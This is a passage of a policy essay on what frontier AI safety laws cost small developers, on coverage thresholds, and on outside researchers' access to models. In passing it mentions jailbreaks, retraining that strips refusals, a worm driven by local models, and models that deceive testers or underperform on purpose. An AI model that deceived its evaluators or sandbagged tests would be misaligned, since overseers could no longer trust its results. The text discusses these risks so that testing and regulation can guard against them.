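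The study also simulates two imaginary companies. When fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000, a start-up with $2 million in revenue goes from a 13 per cent operating profit to a 7 per cent loss, while the profit margin of a "tech giant" falls only from 22 to 20 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but the "tech giant" has revenue of just $20 million, the same as the smallest company in the worked budget.

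One self-driving firm's experience is weak evidence about frontier safety rules. PerceptIn needed permission to put vehicles on public roads, often from both national and local officials. The same two executives' *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021) reports that commercial launch took at least eight months after the technology was ready. California's SB 53 doesn't require a licence before release, and a developer can write one framework for all its customers instead of negotiating with each city.

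The more useful lesson from PerceptIn is that open-ended questions are harder for a developer to plan for than a form with 40 boxes, because the official asking them doesn't yet know what would count as a satisfactory answer. Frontier developers could face the same problem if a regulator asked them to prove that a model was safe without specifying what evidence it would accept.

### Sharing the work

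Developers could avoid some of these costs by sharing tests. Hugging Face points out that a laboratory, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model, because earlier testers published only a final score. If testers released full records in a common format, others could build on them. But developers would still have to test each new model. Sharing questions widely also makes it easier for a company to train its model on the answers, deliberately or by accident.

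Human trials are well suited to pooling because most of their costs are fixed. METR's post suggests that companies could fund trials together, perhaps twice a year, and notes that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. If ten developers split the $1.9 million equally, each would pay $190,000. The author thinks a shortage of skilled organisers is a bigger obstacle than money.

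A pooled trial would be less useful to developers that publish their weights, including many small ones. They can't tighten the safeguards if the results arrive a few months after release, so they would have to delay the release or rely on cheaper tests.

For legal work, Wu and Liu propose "compliance-as-a-service", in which a specialist firm learns the rules once and spreads the cost over many start-ups. Templates for frameworks and incident reports would help in a similar way. Outsiders can also help write the framework, as SaferAI did for G42, but the developer would still need its own staff to carry out the commitments in it.

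AI can make testing cheaper. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that watches an agent and predicts whether it will succeed, so that testers can stop a run early. A single pass through one set of software tasks can cost more than $2,200, so the savings could be large. In a safety test, however, stopping early could miss a dangerous action that the agent would have taken near the end.

Another system uses an AI model to look for faults in the tests themselves. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of checking a set of 500 tasks at $200 to $400.

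If AI halved the cost of the small company's researchers and legal officer, its reduced budget would fall from $3.37 million to $2.8 million, or from 17 to 14 per cent of revenue. Most of the remaining cost would be for security, infrastructure and outside checks.

### Rules that wait for automation

Some lawyers would write this expected saving into the law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes "automatability triggers", under which a legislature would pass a safety rule now that would take effect only when AI could do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. O'Keefe and Frazier make this proposal jointly, although they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI.

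Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain dangerous models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that substantially helps someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met four conditions:

- It can determine whether the law covers a model.
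- It wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of harmless models and misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones.
- Every regulated company can buy it on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

A price cap like this would help small companies a great deal, replacing a $190,000 share of a human trial with a $10,000 bill, though these numbers are illustrative. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect the promise of future customers to encourage companies to build the tools.

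They expect AI to take over many other tasks, including routine safety tests, transparency reports, staff training and letters to regulators. Some of that is already realistic, given how many AI agents Anthropic has doing research and engineering. But software can't guard a data centre's doors or shorten a compulsory six-month wait, and some tests are designed to use human attackers.

The main objection to a trigger is that the dangers may arrive before the tools. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and say the decision to use one depends on whether a legislature worries more about regulating too early or too late. In their example, a developer could legally export a dangerous model until someone built a cheap and accurate test. Companies that wanted to avoid the law would also have a reason not to help build one.

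The accuracy condition might delay the law for a very long time. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, an official would need to see it identify about 300 of them without missing any. There may never be 300 independently developed models that experts agree are dangerous in this way. The draft leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", so the Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but the 1 per cent limit would then mean little. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could use the automated test as a training signal to make a model better at engineering pathogens.

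A trigger makes more sense for expensive duties that can be delayed with little harm, such as detailed periodic reports. It makes less sense for incident notices, because they cost little to send and the government needs them most while the tools for preventing incidents are still poor.

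## Deciding which smaller developers to exempt

A legislature that doesn't want to wait for cheaper compliance tools can exempt small companies outright, but it must then decide which companies count as small. A developer with almost no revenue may have billions of dollars from investors, and one with a modest budget may still release a model nearly as capable as the leading models.

### The argument that rules protect large companies

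The investment firm a16z, which calls start-ups "Little Tech", argues that costly rules on model development would produce "a more concentrated AI market and fewer choices for consumers". Compliance takes staff and money away from building products, and large companies have more of both. The worked budget supports this argument, because the fixed costs are a far heavier burden for the smallest company. The firm's investments include the model developers Mistral and xAI.

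An opinion article in Fortune claims that state legislators have built "a moat around incumbents while crushing the startups that might challenge them". Its main example is the self-driving start-up PerceptIn, which it says budgeted $10,000 for American AI rules and paid more than $344,000 per project. The article is comparing the budget for one pilot with the average cost across all projects, and none of the cases Wu and Liu describe was in the United States. It also credits the analysis to Harvard researchers, although PerceptIn's executives wrote it.

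Large companies can also gain when a legislature requires what the leading developers already do, because they pay almost nothing extra to comply, while a newcomer has to build the same systems from scratch. SB 53 is a law of this kind. Legislators may have had a good reason to base it on existing practice, which is at least known to be feasible.

Customers can impose costs on a company that the law exempts. Suppose a bank will buy an AI system only from a supplier with an independent safety audit, and a basic audit costs $450,000. If a start-up's only large contract is worth $2 million, the audit takes 22.5 per cent of that income. A developer with a thousand such customers can use one audit for all of them.

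### Which companies the laws cover

The usual reply is that the frontier laws already exempt nearly everyone. In May 2025 a16z asked legislators to use revenue thresholds, and four months later California adopted a revenue threshold for the heavier duties in SB 53. Two federal bills introduced in July 2026 combine financial tests in other ways.

| Law or bill | Computing power used in training | Financial test |
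|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, first tier | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
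| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Training cost above $100 million, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

A developer whose model crosses the European threshold can argue that the model does not pose large-scale risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risks. The code of practice also allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways. This reduces their paperwork, but they still have to assess the risks.

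The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt to match duties to size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the tiers, which are based on spending over the preceding 36 months. Every developer above the computing threshold would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Large developers would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers would have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess their protections continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

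The first tier of the FRONTIER Act has no financial test, so it would include a start-up that trains a large enough model before having any customers. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone, but this is true only of the upper tiers.

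Such a start-up would also be subject to the bill's emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, or its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which a company with one model might have nothing to sell, while Google could still sell other products. Only the outside organisations that assess very large developers would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary, and they would have 72 hours to do so. The government would therefore be less likely to hear about a dangerous model at a small developer.

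The bill's definition of an incident includes loss of control even if no one is hurt. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law did not cover.

Congress has not passed the bill. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Obernolte, its Republican author, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, the Democratic author, is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

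The bill's main change, as introduced, would be to stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risk. It would also let the Commerce Department raise the federal thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Exemptions could therefore grow without a vote in Congress, and states could not impose new obligations of these kinds on the exempted developers. Trahan's outline of 19 November would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could then cover smaller developers.

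*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules could burden smaller businesses most. His point is reasonable for rules that apply to every online service, such as the age-verification laws he cited. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, because a company already exempt in California and New York would save little if Congress replaced both states' laws with a single one.

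### What each threshold misses

A computing threshold is simple to state, but the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same training costs about $35 million four years later, and the law may cover companies that lawmakers meant to exempt.

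According to a16z, regulators are unlikely to keep up with this. The firm cites a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require approval for models with more than a billion parameters (the model's weights), and notes that two years later open models had as many as 670 billion. That limit was based on a model's size rather than the computing power used to train it, but both kinds of limit go out of date in the same way. California's technology department can recommend new definitions, but only the state legislature can adopt them, according to Future of Privacy Forum.

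The threshold also misses capable models that took little computing power. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. According to A16z, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a million worked answers from its own large model to train a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens each, the extra training took roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, about one fifty-thousandth of California's threshold. That costs about $3,000 at the rental price above, though A16z puts it below $1,000.

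The same example shows why training cost is hard to use. A16z estimates that the final run cost less than $1,000 but that all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research behind the model cost closer to $1 billion. The model is therefore far below or far above a $100 million threshold, depending on which costs the law counts. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids some of this dispute by valuing computing power at American cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would still leave out much of the research before the final run, which a16z estimates at up to 90 per cent of the true cost.

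Revenue is easier to check because companies already keep accounts, and it roughly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Safe Superintelligence had no product on sale when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. A developer that gives its weights away may also earn little from a model that millions of people use.

The level of a revenue threshold matters at least as much as the choice to use revenue. A16z suggests that legislators could borrow a $550 billion cut-off from a bill about market power, and argues that a Texas proposal of $100 billion would still separate start-ups from large companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had revenue close to $100 billion in 2025, so either threshold would have exempted two of the leading frontier developers, which goes well beyond protecting start-ups.

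Combining revenue and spending tests can close some gaps but open others. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover a company with $60 million in revenue that spends $1 billion on development. But a developer counts as large only if it meets both a revenue and a spending condition, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing would have only the first-tier duties. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover that laboratory at all. A better rule would put a developer in the higher tier if it crossed either a high revenue threshold or a high spending threshold.

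### One company crossing the lines

The example is an imaginary American start-up that also sells its models in Europe. The last column shows what it would have to do if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Stage | Training | Annual revenue | Development spending over 36 months | California | European Union | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapts a small published model | $5 million | $10 million | No duties | No frontier duties | No duties |
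| 2 | 3 × 10^25 operations | $20 million | $120 million | No duties | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | No duties |
| 3 | 2 × 10^26 operations | $60 million | $600 million | Transparency reports and incident notices | As before | The same two duties |
| 4 | 5 × 10^26 operations | $300 million | $1.5 billion | As before | As before | Framework, audit and registration added |
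| 5 | 10^27 operations | $600 million | $4 billion | Framework and risk summaries added the following year | As before | As before |

The first American duties are light. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's transparency report includes the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and the model's intended uses. A developer should already know all of these. The incident notice takes little work to send, but the company needs logs and staff to detect an incident.

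The start-up can afford California's heavier duties by the time they apply to it. Even hiring two more legal and reporting officers, for $440,000, would cost less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue. A basic audit under the FRONTIER Act would cost about 0.15 per cent of revenue at the fourth stage. Neither cost seems large enough to make a company limit its growth. But if a much larger company bought the start-up at the third stage, the start-up would move into California's upper tier, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

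European rules require more at an earlier stage. The reduced set of safeguards in the worked budget costs $3.37 million, or 17 per cent of the start-up's revenue when it first crosses the European threshold. Training the model that crosses it costs about $42 million at the rental price used above, so the safeguards add 8 per cent to the cost of the run. Investors who can pay for the training can probably pay for the safeguards too, but the regulatory-advantage argument is strong here.

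### Evidence from data protection law

No one has yet measured whether frontier AI laws concentrate the market. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of almost any size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the law took effect, the websites reduced their use of them for European visitors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent.

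Their measure adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so a dominant company counts heavily. If four suppliers each have 25 per cent, the total is 2,500. If one grows to 43 per cent and the others shrink to 19 per cent each, the total rises by about 17 per cent, to 2,932. Much of the actual increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook.

This result supports the argument about customers more than the one about compliance budgets. Small suppliers lost business because websites chose to drop them, whatever they had spent on compliance. An AI buyer worried about its own liability might also choose a well-known developer over an exempt one. But the overall effects disappeared by the end of 2018 and lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely. That is much less worrying than a permanent advantage for large suppliers across the market.

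In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States before and after the law took effect, so that changes common to both markets cancelled out. In a 2018 version of the study, the number of weekly European deals fell by 17.6 per cent relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. The declines were larger for newer ventures and those that relied on data.

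That is serious evidence that a broad law can hurt young companies. But it covers only the months after the law began, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave, and it doesn't measure market concentration. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many of these ventures needed for their products, so compliance costs may not explain the whole fall. SB 53 places no comparable restriction on start-ups.

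*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, estimates the share of employers' wage bills spent on complying with regulation in general, using records of workers' occupations from 2002 to 2014 and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The average share was 1.34 per cent. It rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then fell, so medium-sized workplaces spent the largest share.

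Exemptions and lighter enforcement could explain why the smallest workplaces spent less. The study counted only labour, however, not equipment or outside audits. If a law exempted only the smallest developers, the worked budget would show the same pattern, with the $20 million company spending nothing, the $500 million company 3.9 per cent of its revenue and the $50 billion company 1.2 per cent. An exemption can therefore protect start-ups but still disadvantage the medium-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders. Duties that rise gradually with company size would help those companies more than one large step.

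### Risks from exempt models

The strongest reason to limit exemptions is that a dangerous model can come from a company that isn't rich. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models, running on local machines, to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. An attacker could run such a worm without sending any requests to a frontier developer's servers, where a monitor might have caught it.

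In their October memo on New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that a computing threshold cannot account for AI agents and that regulators should look at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. A less capable model with access to a hospital's computers may be more dangerous than a more capable one that can only answer questions. They describe the act as defining frontier models partly by training cost, which the March 2026 amendments replaced with a revenue test, but their argument doesn't depend on that detail.

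For open models, they want incident reporting to cover everyone from the developer to the company that deploys the system. The developer of a published model usually can't see what it does on someone else's computer, so a reporting duty on the developer alone will miss most incidents. The company running the agent is better placed to notice that it has sent money to the wrong account or attacked another network.

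This proposal would reach far smaller companies than any of the frontier laws. By early 2026, people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business operations. Requiring a safety framework from every user of such a tool would be absurdly expensive. Matias and Zhang instead recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, along with common standards for describing an incident. A short form for serious events would be a reasonable start, and small businesses should never have to fill it in for minor errors such as a double-booked table.

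They also warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to prevent this. If they are right, a small company could honestly report that its agent did nothing wrong and be mistaken. It would need outside technical help, which an exemption does not provide.

The low safety scores of smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere are weaker evidence, because they mostly reflect what companies promise and disclose. They don't show that either company's models are more dangerous than OpenAI's.

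An exemption could depend on what a model can do instead of who made it, but someone must first pay to test the model. If the law required a full evaluation to decide whether a company was exempt, even exempt companies would pay much of the cost of complying. Government testers could avoid this by examining the most widely used open models and notifying a developer only when the results showed that more work was needed. They would need a larger budget than CAISI has now.

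Until then, dividing the duties by cost makes the most sense. Every developer of a capable model can give a contact address, keep basic logs and report a serious incident. Annual audits and round-the-clock security teams can wait until a company has the money for them, unless a test shows that its model is dangerous. In that case, a company with low revenue should get public help with the safeguards rather than go without them.

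### The planned industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon influence what smaller developers have to do, even where the law exempts them. Their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set rules for incident reports and auditors, turn voluntary safety commitments into specific practices, and support outside testing before release. These details come from a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

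The plan originally involved the government. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers. According to 李, the White House had considered a public-private body and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree on standards among themselves first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that by the end of that month the companies were planning to go ahead on their own.

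In the latest public accounts, from late September, SAFA was still choosing its leaders and deciding what it would do. The working group had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that some in the industry think CAISI lacks the money and expertise for the job.

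The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a White House AI adviser until June 2026 and a general partner at a16z before that. His background might make him more alert to start-ups' concerns, or it might just give the large companies a well-connected advocate. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is among the possible scientific advisers. METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, so Barnes would advise a body that decides who may audit the companies that founded it.

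李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face assessment in the first round but might later if their models became capable enough. This would spare them the cost at first, but the three founders could finish writing the standards before the exempt developers had any reason to take part. A bank or an insurer might adopt those standards within months, and an exempt start-up would then need a SAFA-approved auditor to win a contract with it.

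Meta's objection is broader. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. His approach would avoid a standard written by three competitors, but customers and the public would have to trust what each developer says about its own safety.

FINRA has two protections that SAFA, as reported, lacks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. FINRA also reserves board seats for representatives elected by small firms. SAFA's founders plan to run it without government oversight, and no public account of the plan mentions seats for smaller developers.

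## Keeping academic and independent researchers involved

The frontier laws seldom bind universities, but most of the models academics want to study belong to companies. Academics can't check a safety claim without access to the model, enough computing power and some assurance that the company won't close their accounts or sue. They also need to know what the company has already found.

Outside researchers have found important faults in released models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including safeguards that failed in languages with little text online and ways for customers to remove a model's refusals through the developer's own retraining service. Bommasani and colleagues point out that thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any developer employs, and that these outsiders have no commercial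 ties to the developer. Having many testers helps less with biological weapons, because few people can judge whether a model's instructions would work.

### From public use to a model's internals

Someone with an ordinary account can test only the finished product, including its filters and its limits on how many questions they can ask. If the product won't help with a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or never received the question because a filter blocked it.

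*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides deeper access into black-box, grey-box and white-box types.

| Access | What the tester can do | What it helps to find | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Use the released product | Faults that customers might meet | Everyday misuse |
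| Black-box | Question the model before release, sometimes with its filters off, its refusals removed and its written reasoning visible | Dangerous abilities that the product's safeguards hide | Misuse of an unguarded model |
| Grey-box | See the probability of each output token, the filters' responses and some internal signals; retrain the model on chosen data | Rare behaviour, and abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | Clues to the model's design |
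| White-box | See and change all the internal signals; retrain the model by any method | Hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance on tests | Reconstruction of parts of the model |

If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only read its answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester with grey-box access can calculate the chance directly by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token of that answer, but only if the tester has already thought of the answer.

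White-box methods have been the most useful for uncovering hidden behaviour in open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

Testers need information and time as well as access to the model, and the paper combines all three into access levels. At Level 1, a tester gets black-box access, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and a list of topics left out of its training. Level 2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. Level 3 adds white-box access and the full internal test reports. Every level allows at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most tests under the EU's Code of Practice.

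Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but not to design new ones or repeat many that failed. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 today without much security risk. That seems plausible, since companies have already offered most of its parts at one time or another, but the paper doesn't estimate the staff time required.

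These levels are meant for evaluators a developer invites. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that the EU code expects them to have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. A specialist nonprofit such as METR can organise itself around those rules more easily than a university laboratory whose students change every year. Individuals sometimes receive access too. Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Most academics must use ordinary accounts and whatever research credits they can get.

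### Computing power and who pays for it

At the rental price used earlier, $2 per chip-hour, a training run that crosses California's threshold costs about $139 million. Public funds for research computing are much smaller. In 2026 Utah's legislature approved $15 million for a supercomputer that academics, teachers, government and industry across the state will share, according to the University of Utah's *State-backed AI supercomputer set to expand research capacity across Utah this summer*. That would rent about a tenth of the computing power for one such run. HigherGov lists a $37 million federal award to the University of California San Diego to give researchers access to commercial cloud computing. Even if all of it went on chips, it would cover only about a quarter of the run.

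A university therefore can't repeat a frontier training run to find out where a dangerous behavior came from, but it can afford to test a finished model. An open model with 670 billion weights takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, and they cost about $3,000 a week to rent. Retraining all the weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which requires 134 of these chips and costs about $45,000 a week. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model are much cheaper. The computing gap affects research on how training shapes large models much more than research on how finished models behave.

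California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power and would, if possible, be set up within the University of California. The provision takes effect only when the legislature funds it. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the project, reported in May 2026 that the legislature had not yet provided the money, and the consortium's 14 members cannot take office until it does.

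The consortium's plan is due on 1 January 2027. In August, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, on the state's California Agency Reports list, showed no filing. An outside group has sought donations to write the plan, in Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*. Nearly a year after Governor Newsom signed the law, CalCompute had not given any researcher computing time. Utah's smaller project started with funding, which seems a better approach.

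Grants are another way to pay for the work. The Frontier Model Forum launched its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to support independent research, with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Because a government body sits between OpenAI and the researchers, they should find it easier to criticise the company. Both funds can pay for staff and chips, but a grant does not give researchers permission to test a company's models.

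### Bans, lawsuits and the safe harbour

A researcher has to try to defeat a model's safeguards to find out whether they work. Most developers' terms of service prohibit this, so a researcher who tries it gives the company grounds to close their account and possibly to sue.

A company could sue researchers under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets it sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets round technical measures that protect copyrighted work. How either law applies to a cleverly worded prompt is uncertain, and few academics want to be the test case. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

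Suspended accounts are the more immediate problem. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator copied existing work lost several accounts without warning. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on the same model. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers respond by choosing milder topics or by sharing their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who went ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred entirely.

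Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour in two parts. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue people who research its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In the technical part, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any it closes by mistake. In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, stay away from other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the proposal, the company can't be the only judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves in 2024.

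Criminals who call themselves researchers would gain little from the legal promise, because it covers only people who turn out to have followed the rules. It also doesn't protect anyone from prosecution. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the computer fraud law. But a study of a model's dangerous or biased answers may not count as security research.

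The technical promise is harder to keep. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Many of those bans probably had nothing to do with testing, since the company also bans accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. But staff can't examine that many cases by hand to find the few researchers among them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would help a professor more than an independent researcher, who has no institution to vouch for them.

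More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in support by March 2024, but companies have been slow to adopt the idea:

- OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained ambiguous.
- IBM (2025) published a safe harbour in February 2025, but worded it for security research.
- HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a template for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue and grants limited exemptions from its terms. The announcement did not name any company that had done so.

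Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection. Little had improved by November, when Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They concluded that independent attempts to get past safeguards would still break the rules. They also found problems for other fields, such as Anthropic's restrictions on systems that infer people's emotions, which many psychologists want to study.

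Davidson and colleagues want companies to add a standard "Research Use" section to their terms that would allow sensitive studies with ethical oversight. They read the companies' documents but did not interview researchers, so they can show what the companies could punish but not how often the companies do so.

Longpre and colleagues hoped that a consortium run by NIST would promote safe harbours. The consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 members, many of them universities. Membership lets a university contribute to federal guidelines but gives it no right to test another member's model. The leading developers' terms in force in November 2025 suggest that the consortium had not persuaded them to protect outside testers.

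### Findings that stay among members

Universities are also outside the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings. Suppose one member discovers a jailbreak, all six block it, and the Forum reports an improvement. The companies may have fixed the underlying weakness, or they may have blocked only one wording. An academic with the original prompt could try 50 paraphrases to find out. Without the prompt, nobody outside the group can repeat the test or check the fix, and another researcher may spend months rediscovering the same flaw.

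The loss extends beyond universities because a flaw in a model can affect every product built on it. Bommasani and colleagues want a way to pass outsiders' findings to everyone who may need to act, including the companies that supply training data.

Some findings would still help attackers, so Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing general descriptions of a risk but giving details of a specific flaw first to those who can fix it. Tiered access develops this idea. In the jailbreak example, the public could learn which models were affected, how often the attack worked and whether the fix worked. Vetted researchers could test the prompt on a developer's servers. Only a few specialists would see the models' most dangerous answers.

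The precautions for the middle tier already exist in other industries. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a tester does, and on-site reading rooms for documents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published in May 2026 by RUSI, a British defence research institute, calls for a shared set of access tiers and warns against letting security concerns block safety-critical tests.

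Someone must decide who belongs in each tier, and a company could use that power to keep out its critics. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an access programme with an independent intermediary. The University of Michigan has played that role in social media research, managing researchers' access to Meta's user data. Mozilla also wants companies to label model versions clearly and keep them stable. Otherwise, a researcher who gets a different result from an earlier study can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or the company changed the model.

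### Open tools and open models

Researchers can avoid most of these negotiations by using open safety tools, which anyone can download. These include filters, test sets and programs for studying a model's internal signals. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gemma Scope, which helps researchers break down the signals inside Google's Gemma 2 models into parts they can interpret. A researcher who runs an open model on a university's own machines has white-box access, can keep the same version for years and doesn't risk losing an account.

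This remedy has probably given academics more they can use than any other so far, but it still had large gaps in April 2025. François and colleagues found few tests for images, sound or languages other than English, and weak defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. Many tools duplicated one another or didn't work together. The paper grew out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University funded, and its contributors included staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, who have an interest in open models but were still frank about the gaps.

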